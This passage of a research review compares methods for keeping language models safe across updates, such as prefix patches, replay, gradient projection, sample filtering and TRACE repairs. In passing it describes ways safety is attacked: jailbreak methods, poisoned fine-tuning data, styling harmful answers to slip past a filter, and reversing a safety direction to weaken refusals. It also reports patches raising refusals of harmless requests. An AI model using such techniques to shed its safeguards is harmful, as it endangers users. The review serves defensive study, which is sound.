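A vendor that relied on patches would release more than one, so Arif and colleagues tested three in succession on Llama-2-7B. The first dealt with toxicity, the second with gender bias and the third with harmful requests. They compared these ways of combining them:

- In sequential training, the same 50 vectors learn each task in turn.
- In stacked training, the first 50 vectors stay fixed and the researchers train another 50 for the next problem, so three problems need 150 vectors.
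- In averaging, the researchers train the patches separately, then take the mean of the corresponding numbers.

They measured forgetting as the change in a score between the moment when a patch has just fixed a problem and the end of the sequence:

F_i = m_i(after the later patches) − m_i(just after patch i)

Lower scores are better for toxicity and bias, so a positive F means the problem has partly returned. The table shows results after all three patches and, for comparison, after the toxicity patch alone.

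| Patches | Toxic rate | Text with gendered words | Safe answers to harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 66% | 10% |
| Toxicity only | 43% | 70% | Not tested |
| Three, sequential | 85% | 18% | 94% |
| Three, stacked | 93% | 22% | 100% |
| Three, averaged | 99% | 56% | 8% |

With sequential training, F for toxicity was 42 percentage points, so the later patches undid almost three-quarters of the original 57-point improvement. With stacking, they undid seven-eighths of it. The problem patched last was always the best protected. A vendor that checked only the newest patch before release would have seen the share of safe answers to harmful requests rise from 10% to 94% or more, but would have missed the losses on earlier problems.

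The toxic rate is a strict measure because a prompt counts as toxic if at least one of its 25 answers is toxic. If every answer were equally likely to be toxic, a toxic rate of 43% would mean that 2.2% of answers were toxic, and a rate of 85% would mean 7.3%. These conversions are rough because prompts differ, but they suggest that users would have seen toxic answers about three times as often after the later patches.

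A shorter experiment, with only the toxicity and bias patches, shows the damage building up. Sequential training raised the toxic rate from 43% to 58% at the second patch, compared with 85% after three. With stacked patches, the rate had already reached 83% after two. Mixing old toxicity examples into the bias training kept the text more fluent but did not lower the toxic rate, which was 58% with or without them.

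Stacking causes some forgetting even though it never changes the first 50 vectors. A vector affects the answer only through the attention the model gives it, and the model divides a fixed total of attention among everything in its input. If all the vectors in a patch attracted equal attention, adding 50 more would halve the first patch's share. The new vectors can also push the model in a different direction. In either case, the model no longer responds to the first patch as it did during training.

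Averaging fails for a different reason. The patches were trained separately, so the seventh vector in the toxicity patch has no particular connection with the seventh vector in the bias patch, and their average may not have any useful effect on the model. With two patches averaged, the toxic rate was 100%, the same as with no patch. With three, the model answered 8% of harmful requests safely, compared with 10% for the unpatched model. Arif and colleagues call this worse than no patch, but the test had only 77 requests, so the difference is about two answers.

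These results contradict one of the main claims for the method. Arif and colleagues call their updates "composable" and conclude that customers can combine specialised patches by placing them one after another. The closest test was stacking, in which they trained the second patch with the first already in place and still lost most of the protection against toxicity. Customers who join two patches that the vendor trained separately have even less reason to expect both to work.

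The results for the bias patch alone are another reason for caution about such combinations. The patch seemed to cut the toxic rate from 100% to 0%, although it was not trained on toxicity. But it also made the model's text on those prompts highly repetitive, and the researchers advise against treating the drop as a real improvement. A vendor that looked only at the safety scores might have concluded that the patch had fixed both bias and toxicity.

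Retraining one patch on all three problems together would probably avoid some of the conflict and take only a few GPU-hours, but the experiments did not include this. They also addressed the problems in only one order, so it is unclear whether protection against harmful requests would have been as fragile as protection against toxicity if it had come first.

### How far the evidence goes

The tested models are all small, with 7 to 13 billion parameters, and date from 2023 or 2024. The toxicity tests started from models without safety training, which no careful company would offer to the public. For the tests on harmful requests, the researchers first fine-tuned each model on ordinary instructions so that it would comply more readily. These starting points made it unusually easy for the patch to produce large improvements. It is much harder to find and fix the few remaining failures of a model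 that already refuses most harmful requests.

The published results for harmful requests also don't show how the patched model handles harmless ones. A patch that made the model refuse everything would score a perfect 0% on the attack test. The knowledge test would not reveal this, because the researchers ran it on models with the toxicity patch. In its work on classifiers, by contrast, Anthropic measured how often each version blocked real traffic.

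The perplexity figures for harmful requests raise another doubt. Arif and colleagues report exactly the same value for each patched model and its safer reference model: 9.0158 for Gemma2-9B, 9.2847 for Mistral-7B and 8.7634 for Llama-3-8B. They call the values "similar" and do not explain the match. Word-for-word identical refusals to every request would give equal figures, but the published examples differ by a few words, and the models chose their words partly at random. Someone may have copied the figures from one row to another by mistake. Such a mistake would not directly affect the attack results, but the possibility is a reason to want an independent repeat.

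The toxicity results also vary between tests. For Llama-2-7B with its toxicity patch, the toxic rate is 18.3% in the test that also measured general knowledge, 12.5% in another and 43% in the test of successive patches. The last two both used 25 answers per prompt, so the number of attempts cannot explain the difference between them. Separate training runs may have produced patches of different quality. This variation is smaller than the rise to 85% or more, but at least as large as the gap between sequential and stacked training.

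Arif and colleagues tested three jailbreak methods on a sample of 100 requests. The first used another language model to revise each prompt in response to the target's answers, the second added disruptive strings of tokens, and the third used templates from the internet. All three succeeded every time against the unpatched models and never against the patched ones. However, the first was limited to five queries per request, the second was simplified, and none was designed specifically to defeat a trained prefix. The researchers accept that stronger adaptive attacks remain an open question.

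### When customers hold the weights

A vendor that runs the model on its own servers can add a patch for everyone at once and keep it in place. This is also true when customers fine-tune a model on the vendor's servers. *TRACE* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) studies safety patches for these fine-tuning services, where a customer's training can weaken the model's safeguards and the vendor wants to restore them before the model goes into use.

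A vendor that has published a model's weights can offer a patch but cannot make customers use it. Each customer has to hear about the patch, install it and keep it, and may decide that the added safety is not worth the lost performance. Patches for downloaded models therefore protect the users of companies that want a safe product, but they do nothing against someone who wants harmful answers, because that person can leave the patch's 50 vectors out of the input. Attackers may even learn from the announcement which faults remain in unpatched copies.

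*Defending Against Prompt Injection With a Few DefensiveTokens* (2025) presents this choice as an advantage. It proposes that the provider train about five vectors and let each system developer decide when to use them.

A developer could leave the trained vectors out of an assistant that reads only the company's own manuals, and add them to one that opens emails from strangers. The training examples in *Defending Against Prompt Injection With a Few DefensiveTokens* are constructed in the same way as StruQ's. Half contain no attack, and the rest contain one of two kinds of injection. Adaptive attacks beat StruQ in every case that Nasr and colleagues tested, so the vectors need to be tested against adaptive attacks before a developer relies on them.

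Customers who hold the weights often change them too. A vendor trains a prefix for one exact set of weights, and it may work less well after a customer has fine-tuned the model. Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, looked for a patch that would still work on such altered copies. They start from the vendor's own safety-trained model and compare its activations on two kinds of prompt. In the simplest version, the difference between the averages gives a direction:

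v = mean activation on harmful prompts − mean activation on harmless prompts

They turn this direction into a very small change to the weights that needs no training and that customers can attach to any model descended from the same original. They tested it on eight public relatives of Meta's Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, which scored an average of 4.9 points lower on safety than the original. The patch raised their scores by 8.5 points. But one of the eight was the raw model from before Meta's safety training. The other seven scored about 3.1 points lower than the original on average, and one of the fine-tuned models was safer than the original.

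The side effects depended on the model family. The Llama models changed little in general ability or in how often they refused harmless requests. On models descended from Alibaba's Qwen3-1.7B, gains in safety came with a larger drop in general ability, a larger rise in refusals of harmless requests, or both. Han and Takahashi do not claim that the patch resists adaptive attacks, and they warn that publishing it could help people misuse a model. Subtracting the patch's direction from the weights, instead of adding it, may weaken refusals.

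*HyperSafe* (2026) makes a separate patch for each altered model. A second network takes the model's activations on some sample inputs and generates the weights of a small safety add-on for that model. On fine-tuned models not used in this network's training, the add-ons cut the rate of harmful answers from 19–31% to below 1%, while accuracy on the models' own tasks stayed within 1% of its previous level on average. A vendor could publish the network for customers to run after each round of fine-tuning, but customers could choose not to run it.

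Optional patches also multiply the number of versions in use. Five optional patches allow 32 combinations (2^5), before counting the order of installation or any fine-tuning. Because patches affect one another, testing each one separately is not enough, and a customer may be running a combination that nobody has tested.

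## Changing the weights again without losing earlier fixes

Arif and colleagues left the original weights unchanged, but each new patch still weakened the earlier ones. Fine-tuning the weights themselves carries the same risk and may also make the model worse at ordinary tasks. But it gives the developer more control, because they can choose the training examples, mix in old ones and alter every training step.

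Researchers have tested these options in two situations. In one, the developer adds safety training and wants to keep the model's general ability. In the other, someone trains a safe model on a new task, such as mathematics, and the developer wants it to stay safe. The second situation can arise when customers use the fine-tuning services that OpenAI, Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell, since training on even harmless customer data can weaken a model's refusals.

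### Projecting updates away from general ability

For the first situation, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, proposed a method called OGPSA (orthogonal gradient projection for safety alignment). It removes from each safety update the part most likely to damage general ability:

1. Every few training steps, the program computes the gradient of the model's loss on a few helpful answers and, separately, on a few truthful ones. It draws them from two sets of 200 examples.
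2. It turns the two gradients into directions u_1 and u_2, which have length 1 and are at right angles to each other.
3. It computes the safety gradient g, subtracts the parts that lie along those directions, and updates the weights with what is left:

g′ = g − (g · u_1) u_1 − (g · u_2) u_2

For example, a model might have only two weights and one protected direction, (1, 0). If safety training would change the weights by (3, 4), the part of that change along the protected direction is 3 × 1 + 4 × 0 = 3, so the program subtracts (3, 0) and applies (0, 4).

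Suppose the loss on helpful answers rises by x + 0.05y² when the two weights change by x and y. Its gradient at the start is (1, 0). The full update would raise this loss by 3.8, while the projected one raises it by 0.8. The remaining increase comes from the curvature of the loss, which the gradient does not capture. After the step the gradient is (1, 0.4), so the direction to protect has changed and OGPSA has to keep recomputing it. When the researchers computed the directions only once, Qwen2.5-7B answered 1.5% of SimpleQA questions correctly after preference training (DPO), compared with 3.4% when they refreshed the directions every five steps.

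Protection slows the safety training. The expected drop in the safety loss is proportional to the squared length of the gradient, so changing the gradient from (3, 4) to (0, 4) keeps 16/25, or 64%, of the progress per step.

Sun and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on 10,000 harmful requests paired with refusals, first with ordinary fine-tuning and then with DPO. The table shows percentage scores on four of their ten tests and the average over all ten.

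| Test | Qwen: before | Safety training | With OGPSA | Llama: before | Safety training | With OGPSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses toxic requests (WildChat) | 16.0 | 65.8 | 63.6 | 15.8 | 59.4 | 45.8 |
| Withstands two jailbreak methods (StrongReject) | 44.8 | 95.5 | 97.1 | 56.6 | 99.9 | 94.5 |
| Follows instructions (IFEval) | 64.3 | 51.9 | 64.0 | 67.3 | 43.3 | 57.7 |
| Short factual questions (SimpleQA) | 3.3 | 0.5 | 3.0 | 1.9 | 0.3 | 3.3 |
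| "Average gain" | – | 34.0 | 42.7 | – | 19.7 | 33.0 |

The headline result, in the last row, is the mean of the relative changes on the ten tests, compared with the model before safety training, so 42.7% does not mean that the model became 42.7% safer or more capable. A relative change can be very large when the starting score is low. Qwen's rise on WildChat counts as +311%, and its fall on SimpleQA from 3.3 to 0.5 counts as −84%.

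SimpleQA accounts for 7.5 points of OGPSA's 8.8-point lead on Qwen. On Llama, the lead disappears when SimpleQA is excluded, as the average over the other nine tests is 28.6% with OGPSA and 31.4% without it. The instruction-following scores are better evidence for OGPSA, which recovered nearly all of Qwen's loss and about 60% of Llama's. But with OGPSA, Llama refused fewer toxic requests and resisted jailbreaks less well than after ordinary safety training.

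None of the ten tests measures how often the model refuses harmless requests, although every safe answer in the training data was a refusal. It is also unclear what the protected directions represent, because Qwen kept its score on factual questions just as well when the researchers replaced both reference sets with 200 school mathematics problems.

OGPSA took 61% longer than plain fine-tuning. Mixing in 10,000 general examples, the usual remedy, took 125% longer and diluted the safety training. After both training stages with the mixed data, Qwen's jailbreak score was only 73.2%.

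A developer could use the same projection to protect an earlier safety fix by adding examples of that fix to the reference data. Sun and colleagues did not test this, and never protected more than two directions at once. Each direction has one number per weight, so it takes up about 14 gigabytes for a model with 7 billion weights at two bytes per number. Storing one direction for each of a hundred fixes would take about 1.4 terabytes.

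### Replaying old examples

The second situation bears more directly on whether earlier fixes survive. In *Unforgotten Safety*, Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) treated safety as the first task a model learns and the customer's task as the second. They trained Llama-2-7B to be safe on 10,000 examples, half of them harmful requests with refusals and half harmless requests that sound dangerous. They then fine-tuned it on mathematics, film reviews or programming. After fine-tuning on 5,000 ordinary mathematics problems, 66.0% of harmful requests succeeded.

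The group tried six methods from continual learning, the study of models that learn one task after another:

- Dark experience replay (DER) mixes stored safety examples into the new training. It also stores the scores that the safe model gave to every possible next token.
- Refresh Learning replays safety examples too, but makes the model partly unlearn before each step so that it doesn't memorise them too closely.
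- A-GEM uses stored examples only to compute a safety gradient, and corrects the customer's update when the two conflict.
- Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) estimates how much each weight matters for safety and penalises changes to the important ones.
- Learning without forgetting (LwF) keeps the model's internal activity on the customer's data close to that of the safe model.
- MagMax merges the weights after training. For each weight, it keeps whichever task's change was larger.

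DER minimises this loss:

L = L_task + λ · E‖f_θ(x) − z‖²

L_task is the ordinary loss on the customer's data, x is a stored request, z is the safe model's list of scores, and f_θ(x) is the current model's list. The stored scores also show how much higher the safe model scored a refusal than the alternatives, which the text of the refusal does not show.

A-GEM protects safety while the model learns something else, which is almost the reverse of OGPSA. It also projects less often, because it changes the update only when the two gradients conflict. Suppose the customer's gradient is (3, 4). If the safety gradient is (−1, 0), the two conflict and A-GEM reduces the update to (0, 4). If the safety gradient is (1, 0), the same update helps safety, so A-GEM leaves it alone. OGPSA would reduce the update to (0, 4) in both cases.

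The table gives the results for mathematics. In the "poisoned" test, a tenth of the customer's examples were harmful requests with harmful answers.

| Method | Attack success, clean data | Attack success, poisoned data | Mathematics score, clean data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 66.0% | 76.7% | 24.8% |
| DER | 0.5% | 2.3% | 22.0% |
| Refresh Learning | 0.2% | Not tested | 22.0% |
| A-GEM | 0.9% | 16.6% | 22.6% |
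| LwF | 2.7% | 2.7% | 20.4% |
| MagMax | 16.0% | Not tested | 22.8% |
| EWC | 44.8% | Not tested | 23.8% |

Methods that kept some safety examples did best on clean data. EWC probably failed because a model can become unsafe through many small changes to weights that each look unimportant, though the experiment did not test that explanation. A-GEM worked less well when the data contained harmful answers, since the customer's examples then directly conflicted with the safety training.

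DER worked better. Even when 30% of the customer's data was harmful, only 4.8% of attacks succeeded, compared with 84.8% after ordinary fine-tuning. It also needed few stored requests. Attacks succeeded 2.3% of the time with 250 requests and 3.5% with 50. DER also cut attack success from about 80% to 7.1% on Mistral-7B and 4.0% on Gemma-2B.

LwF appears to resist light poisoning just as well, but its published results may contain a copying error. Across the three tasks, five of its six main figures are identical in the tables for clean and poisoned data. When a fifth of the mathematics data was harmful, attack success against LwF rose to 55.6%.

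Replay made the models more likely to refuse harmless requests. After poisoned training on mathematics, a model using the replay method DER refused 14.4% of safe prompts chosen to sound dangerous, compared with 3.0% for a model using LwF. A model with ordinary fine-tuning refused 1.3%, but it had largely stopped refusing anything. DER also scored about a ninth lower than ordinary fine-tuning on the mathematics test.

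Each model learned only one new task after its safety training, so the results provide little evidence about a long series of updates. The memory would grow with every fix, and a hundred fixes with 250 examples each would bring it to 25,000 examples, more than the whole original safety set.

### Leaving out the examples that do most damage

In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three models on four harmless tasks in turn: general instructions, school mathematics, medical questions and reading comprehension. Their method stores no safety examples and drops the new examples that seem most likely to damage safety.

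To choose, the program measures how strongly each example would change the model, using the length of its gradient:

G_i = ‖∇L(x_i, y_i; θ)‖

The method first discards examples whose loss is more than one standard deviation from the average. It then keeps the remaining examples whose G is closest to the median, up to a fifth of the batch.

A large gradient means the example's answer is far from what the model would have written. In this data, most such examples were tasks with very short answers. A safety-trained chatbot tends to explain its answers, so learning to reply in one word requires a large change of style. Bach and colleagues suspect that such examples push the model back towards its behaviour before safety training. When they trained Qwen2.5-7B on 3,000 examples with the largest gradients, its predictions did move closer to those it made before safety training. Attacks then succeeded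 18.4% of the time, compared with 12.7% after training on a random selection, 5.8% after training on examples with gradients near the median, and 2.1% before training on any of these examples.

The next table shows attack success averaged over the stages of the four-task series.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 36.7% | 44.2% | 16.6% |
| Random selection | 31.1% | 31.9% | 11.8% |
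| EWC | 17.4% | 40.2% | 14.1% |
| O-LoRA | 16.5% | 23.3% | 6.8% |
| Median gradients | 10.2% | 18.3% | 6.0% |

Random selection helped a little, so some of the benefit comes from training on less data. Capping the size of each update barely helped Qwen2.5 (31.2%), which suggests that the choice of examples matters, not just the size of the updates.

O-LoRA, the method that performed closest to median selection, gives each task an adapter orthogonal to the earlier ones, much as the unlearning system O3 does with deletion requests. The gap between the two methods is small compared with the variation in their results. On Llama, the standard deviations were 28.0 points for O-LoRA and 17.3 for median selection, mostly because safety varied so much between stages. On HarmBench, a broader set of attacks, median selection did better on the same model, scoring 5.0% against O-LoRA's 10.0% (lower is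 better).

Median selection also helped preserve the models' performance on earlier tasks. At one stage of the series, ordinary training on medical questions lowered Qwen3-4B's mathematics score by 32.5 points, while training with median selection lowered it by only 2.5. The method increases computation by 51%. Keeping the examples with the smallest gradients was even safer, with attack success rates of 8.4%, 13.3% and 3.0% on the three models, but it lowered task performance by 0.8 to 1.9 points.

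Some safety was still lost. The two larger models started with attack success rates of 2.1% and 3.2%, and their averages with median selection were five to six times as high. The tests also used harmless customer data. A customer who wanted an unsafe model could write harmful answers in the chatbot's own long-winded style, which might give those answers moderate gradients and get them past the filter.

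### Repairing a model after a customer's training

A provider can instead let the customer's training run and repair the model afterwards. The common way is to merge weights. The provider trains a deliberately unsafe copy of its model, subtracts that copy's weights from the originals, and adds the difference to the customer's model:

θ_repaired = θ_customer + λ · (θ_safe − θ_unsafe)

The provider must choose λ, the strength of the repair, and no single value suits every customer. A repair strong enough for a model trained on harmful data would ruin one trained on harmless data. When Li and colleagues raised λ in RESTA, one of the merging methods, the share of safe answers from a maliciously trained model rose from 10.5% to 74.4%, but an honest customer's model fell from 50.4% to 6.3% on summarising conversations.

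TRACE, their own method, puts more work into the patch so that the provider doesn't have to adjust its strength. The patch is a LoRA adapter, and training alternates between two phases:

1. With the patch switched off, the program trains the underlying model on one batch of harmful examples and one batch of ordinary tasks. The model becomes slightly less safe.
2. With the patch switched on and the underlying model frozen, the program trains the patch to restore refusals and still do the ordinary tasks.

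The underlying model keeps deteriorating as the phases repeat, so the patch learns to repair both light and heavy damage, whereas a merging patch comes from a single comparison between a safe and an unsafe model. Training on a range of damage seems to matter a great deal. When the researchers trained their patch on the whole series of versions, 100% of answers to harmful requests were safe, compared with 16% when they trained it only on the undamaged model and 9% when they trained it only on the most damaged one.

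Li and colleagues trained one patch for Llama-3.1-8B and one for Qwen3.5-9B, then added each patch unchanged to models fine-tuned on other data. The patched models always gave safe answers when the fine-tuning data contained only harmful examples. In the hardest case, Llama trained on 1,000 harmful examples, the best rival method made only 23% of answers safe. When the fine-tuning data mixed harmful examples with a real task, at least 94% of the patched models' answers were safe, and accuracy on the task stayed within 1.7 points of the unpatched model's. One merging method, SafeDelta, was slightly safer on some of the mixed data, but in one test it cut Llama's mathematics score from 40% to 2%.

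Preparing the TRACE patch took about 21 minutes, and adding it to a customer's model took 0.41 seconds. RESTA took 2.3 minutes to prepare and 6.7 seconds per customer, so TRACE uses less total computing time once a provider has about 176 customers.

The measured improvement depends on the grader. After training on one harmful dataset, at most 10% of the unpatched models' answers were safe according to the main classifiers. When OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna was the grader, it counted refusals to 58% of requests from an unpatched model after the same training, and 96% from the patched model. The patch still helps by this measure, but there was less unsafe behavior to correct.

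The tests contained clearly harmful requests and ordinary tasks, but few borderline requests. During training, every harmful request got the same one-sentence refusal, and Li and colleagues left excessive refusals to future work. They also assumed that customers never see the weights and do not submit repeated training jobs to find a model that the patch fails to fix. Each model received only one patch after one round of customer training, so the experiments do not show whether a later patch for a different problem would undo this one, as happened with the prefixes.

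### Proving a limit on the damage

All these methods need fresh tests after each update. *Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues, 2025) aims for a guarantee that developers can establish before they know what the next update will be. Its method searches for a region around the current weights in which every possible model meets a chosen standard, such as at least 90% accuracy on an earlier task. The developer can then train on any data with any method, but must move the weights back whenever they leave the region.

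The regions are boxes, with a lower and an upper limit for each weight. For example, a classifier with two weights might compute 2w_1 + w_2 for a certain input and be right if the total is positive. Its weights are now (1, 1). If each may move by up to 0.9, the lowest possible total is 2 × 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.3, so every model in the box gets this input right. Suppose training on a new task pushes the weights to (−0.5, 0.4), where the total is −0.6 and the answer is wrong. The program raises the first weight to its lower limit of 0.1, which brings the total to 0.6 and makes the answer right.

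For a real network, the program carries such lower and upper limits through each layer, which takes at most four times as much computation as running the model normally. It then enlarges the box as far as the standard allows, because a box containing only the current weights would be safe but leave no room to change them.

The guarantee also depends on the test sample. If the score for each example lies between 0 and 1, the developer must leave a margin of:

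√(ln(1/β) ÷ 2N)

With 1,000 test examples (N) and an accepted 5% chance of being wrong (β), the margin is 3.9 percentage points. To guarantee 90% accuracy, the worst model in the box must score at least 93.9% on those examples.

This reasoning assumes that future inputs come from the same source as the test examples. That is plausible for handwritten digits but not for jailbreaks, which are inputs that a test set lacks. A developer could prove that no update will weaken refusals of ordinary harmful requests and still have no guarantee against a new attack.

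The other obstacle is size, because the calculated limits become looser as a network gets deeper and wider. This affects the early layers most, since their uncertainty passes through all the later ones, and in a deep network the method can freeze them almost completely. For the digits, the researchers used a network with two small convolutional layers, which scan the image for patterns, and one further layer. They also updated text classifiers that detect hate speech or the tone of reviews, using features from language models. None of these tasks involves a chatbot writing free text, which has vastly more possible answers.

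For successive updates, the developer computes a box, or a set of allowed ranges for the weights, for each task and keeps the weights inside all the boxes. If one task allows a weight to lie between 0.1 and 1.9 and the next between 0.8 and 3, the weight must stay between 0.8 and 1.9. This protects earlier fixes, but each new fix can narrow the ranges available for later ones.

### Editing one behaviour directly

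In model editing, unlike in these training methods, the developer tries to find where the network produces an unwanted answer and changes only that part. One way to find it is to compare the model's activity at each layer as it processes a safe and a harmful answer to the same request, then pick the layer where the activity differs most.

Many editing methods treat a weight matrix W in that layer as a lookup table. A request produces an activation k, and the matrix turns it into Wk, which influences the answer. If v is the output that would lead to a safe answer, the simplest edit is:

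W′ = W + (v − Wk)kᵀ ÷ (kᵀk)

The edited matrix maps k exactly to v. For another activation m, the output changes by the correction made for k, multiplied by kᵀm ÷ kᵀk. The output for m therefore stays the same if m is at right angles to k, and changes by a tenth of the correction if this ratio is 0.1.

One such disturbance is usually harmless, but many can add up. If 100 edits each overlap with an old one by 0.1 and their corrections point in unrelated directions, the combined disturbance is about as large as one full correction (0.1 × √100 = 1). If the corrections all point the same way, the disturbance is ten times as large. Corrections from safety edits may well point the same way, since most of them push the model towards a refusal.

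Mitchell's group ran into this problem with MEND. AlphaEdit, a 2025 method, reduces it with the same idea as OGPSA, projecting each edit away from activations linked to knowledge the model should keep. In the AlphaEdit paper's tests, older editing methods ruined a model's general abilities over a few thousand sequential edits, while AlphaEdit largely preserved them. Those edits changed facts. The closest comparison for removing unwanted text is the unlearning method FIT, which also selects layers.

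A harmful behaviour is harder to edit than a single fact, because each wording of a dangerous request may produce a different activation. Like a filter, an edit can miss reworded requests if it is too narrow, or block harmless questions if it is too broad. Anyone who has the weights can also use the technique, and Alssum and colleagues list earlier research on model editing among the ways to attack a model's safety.
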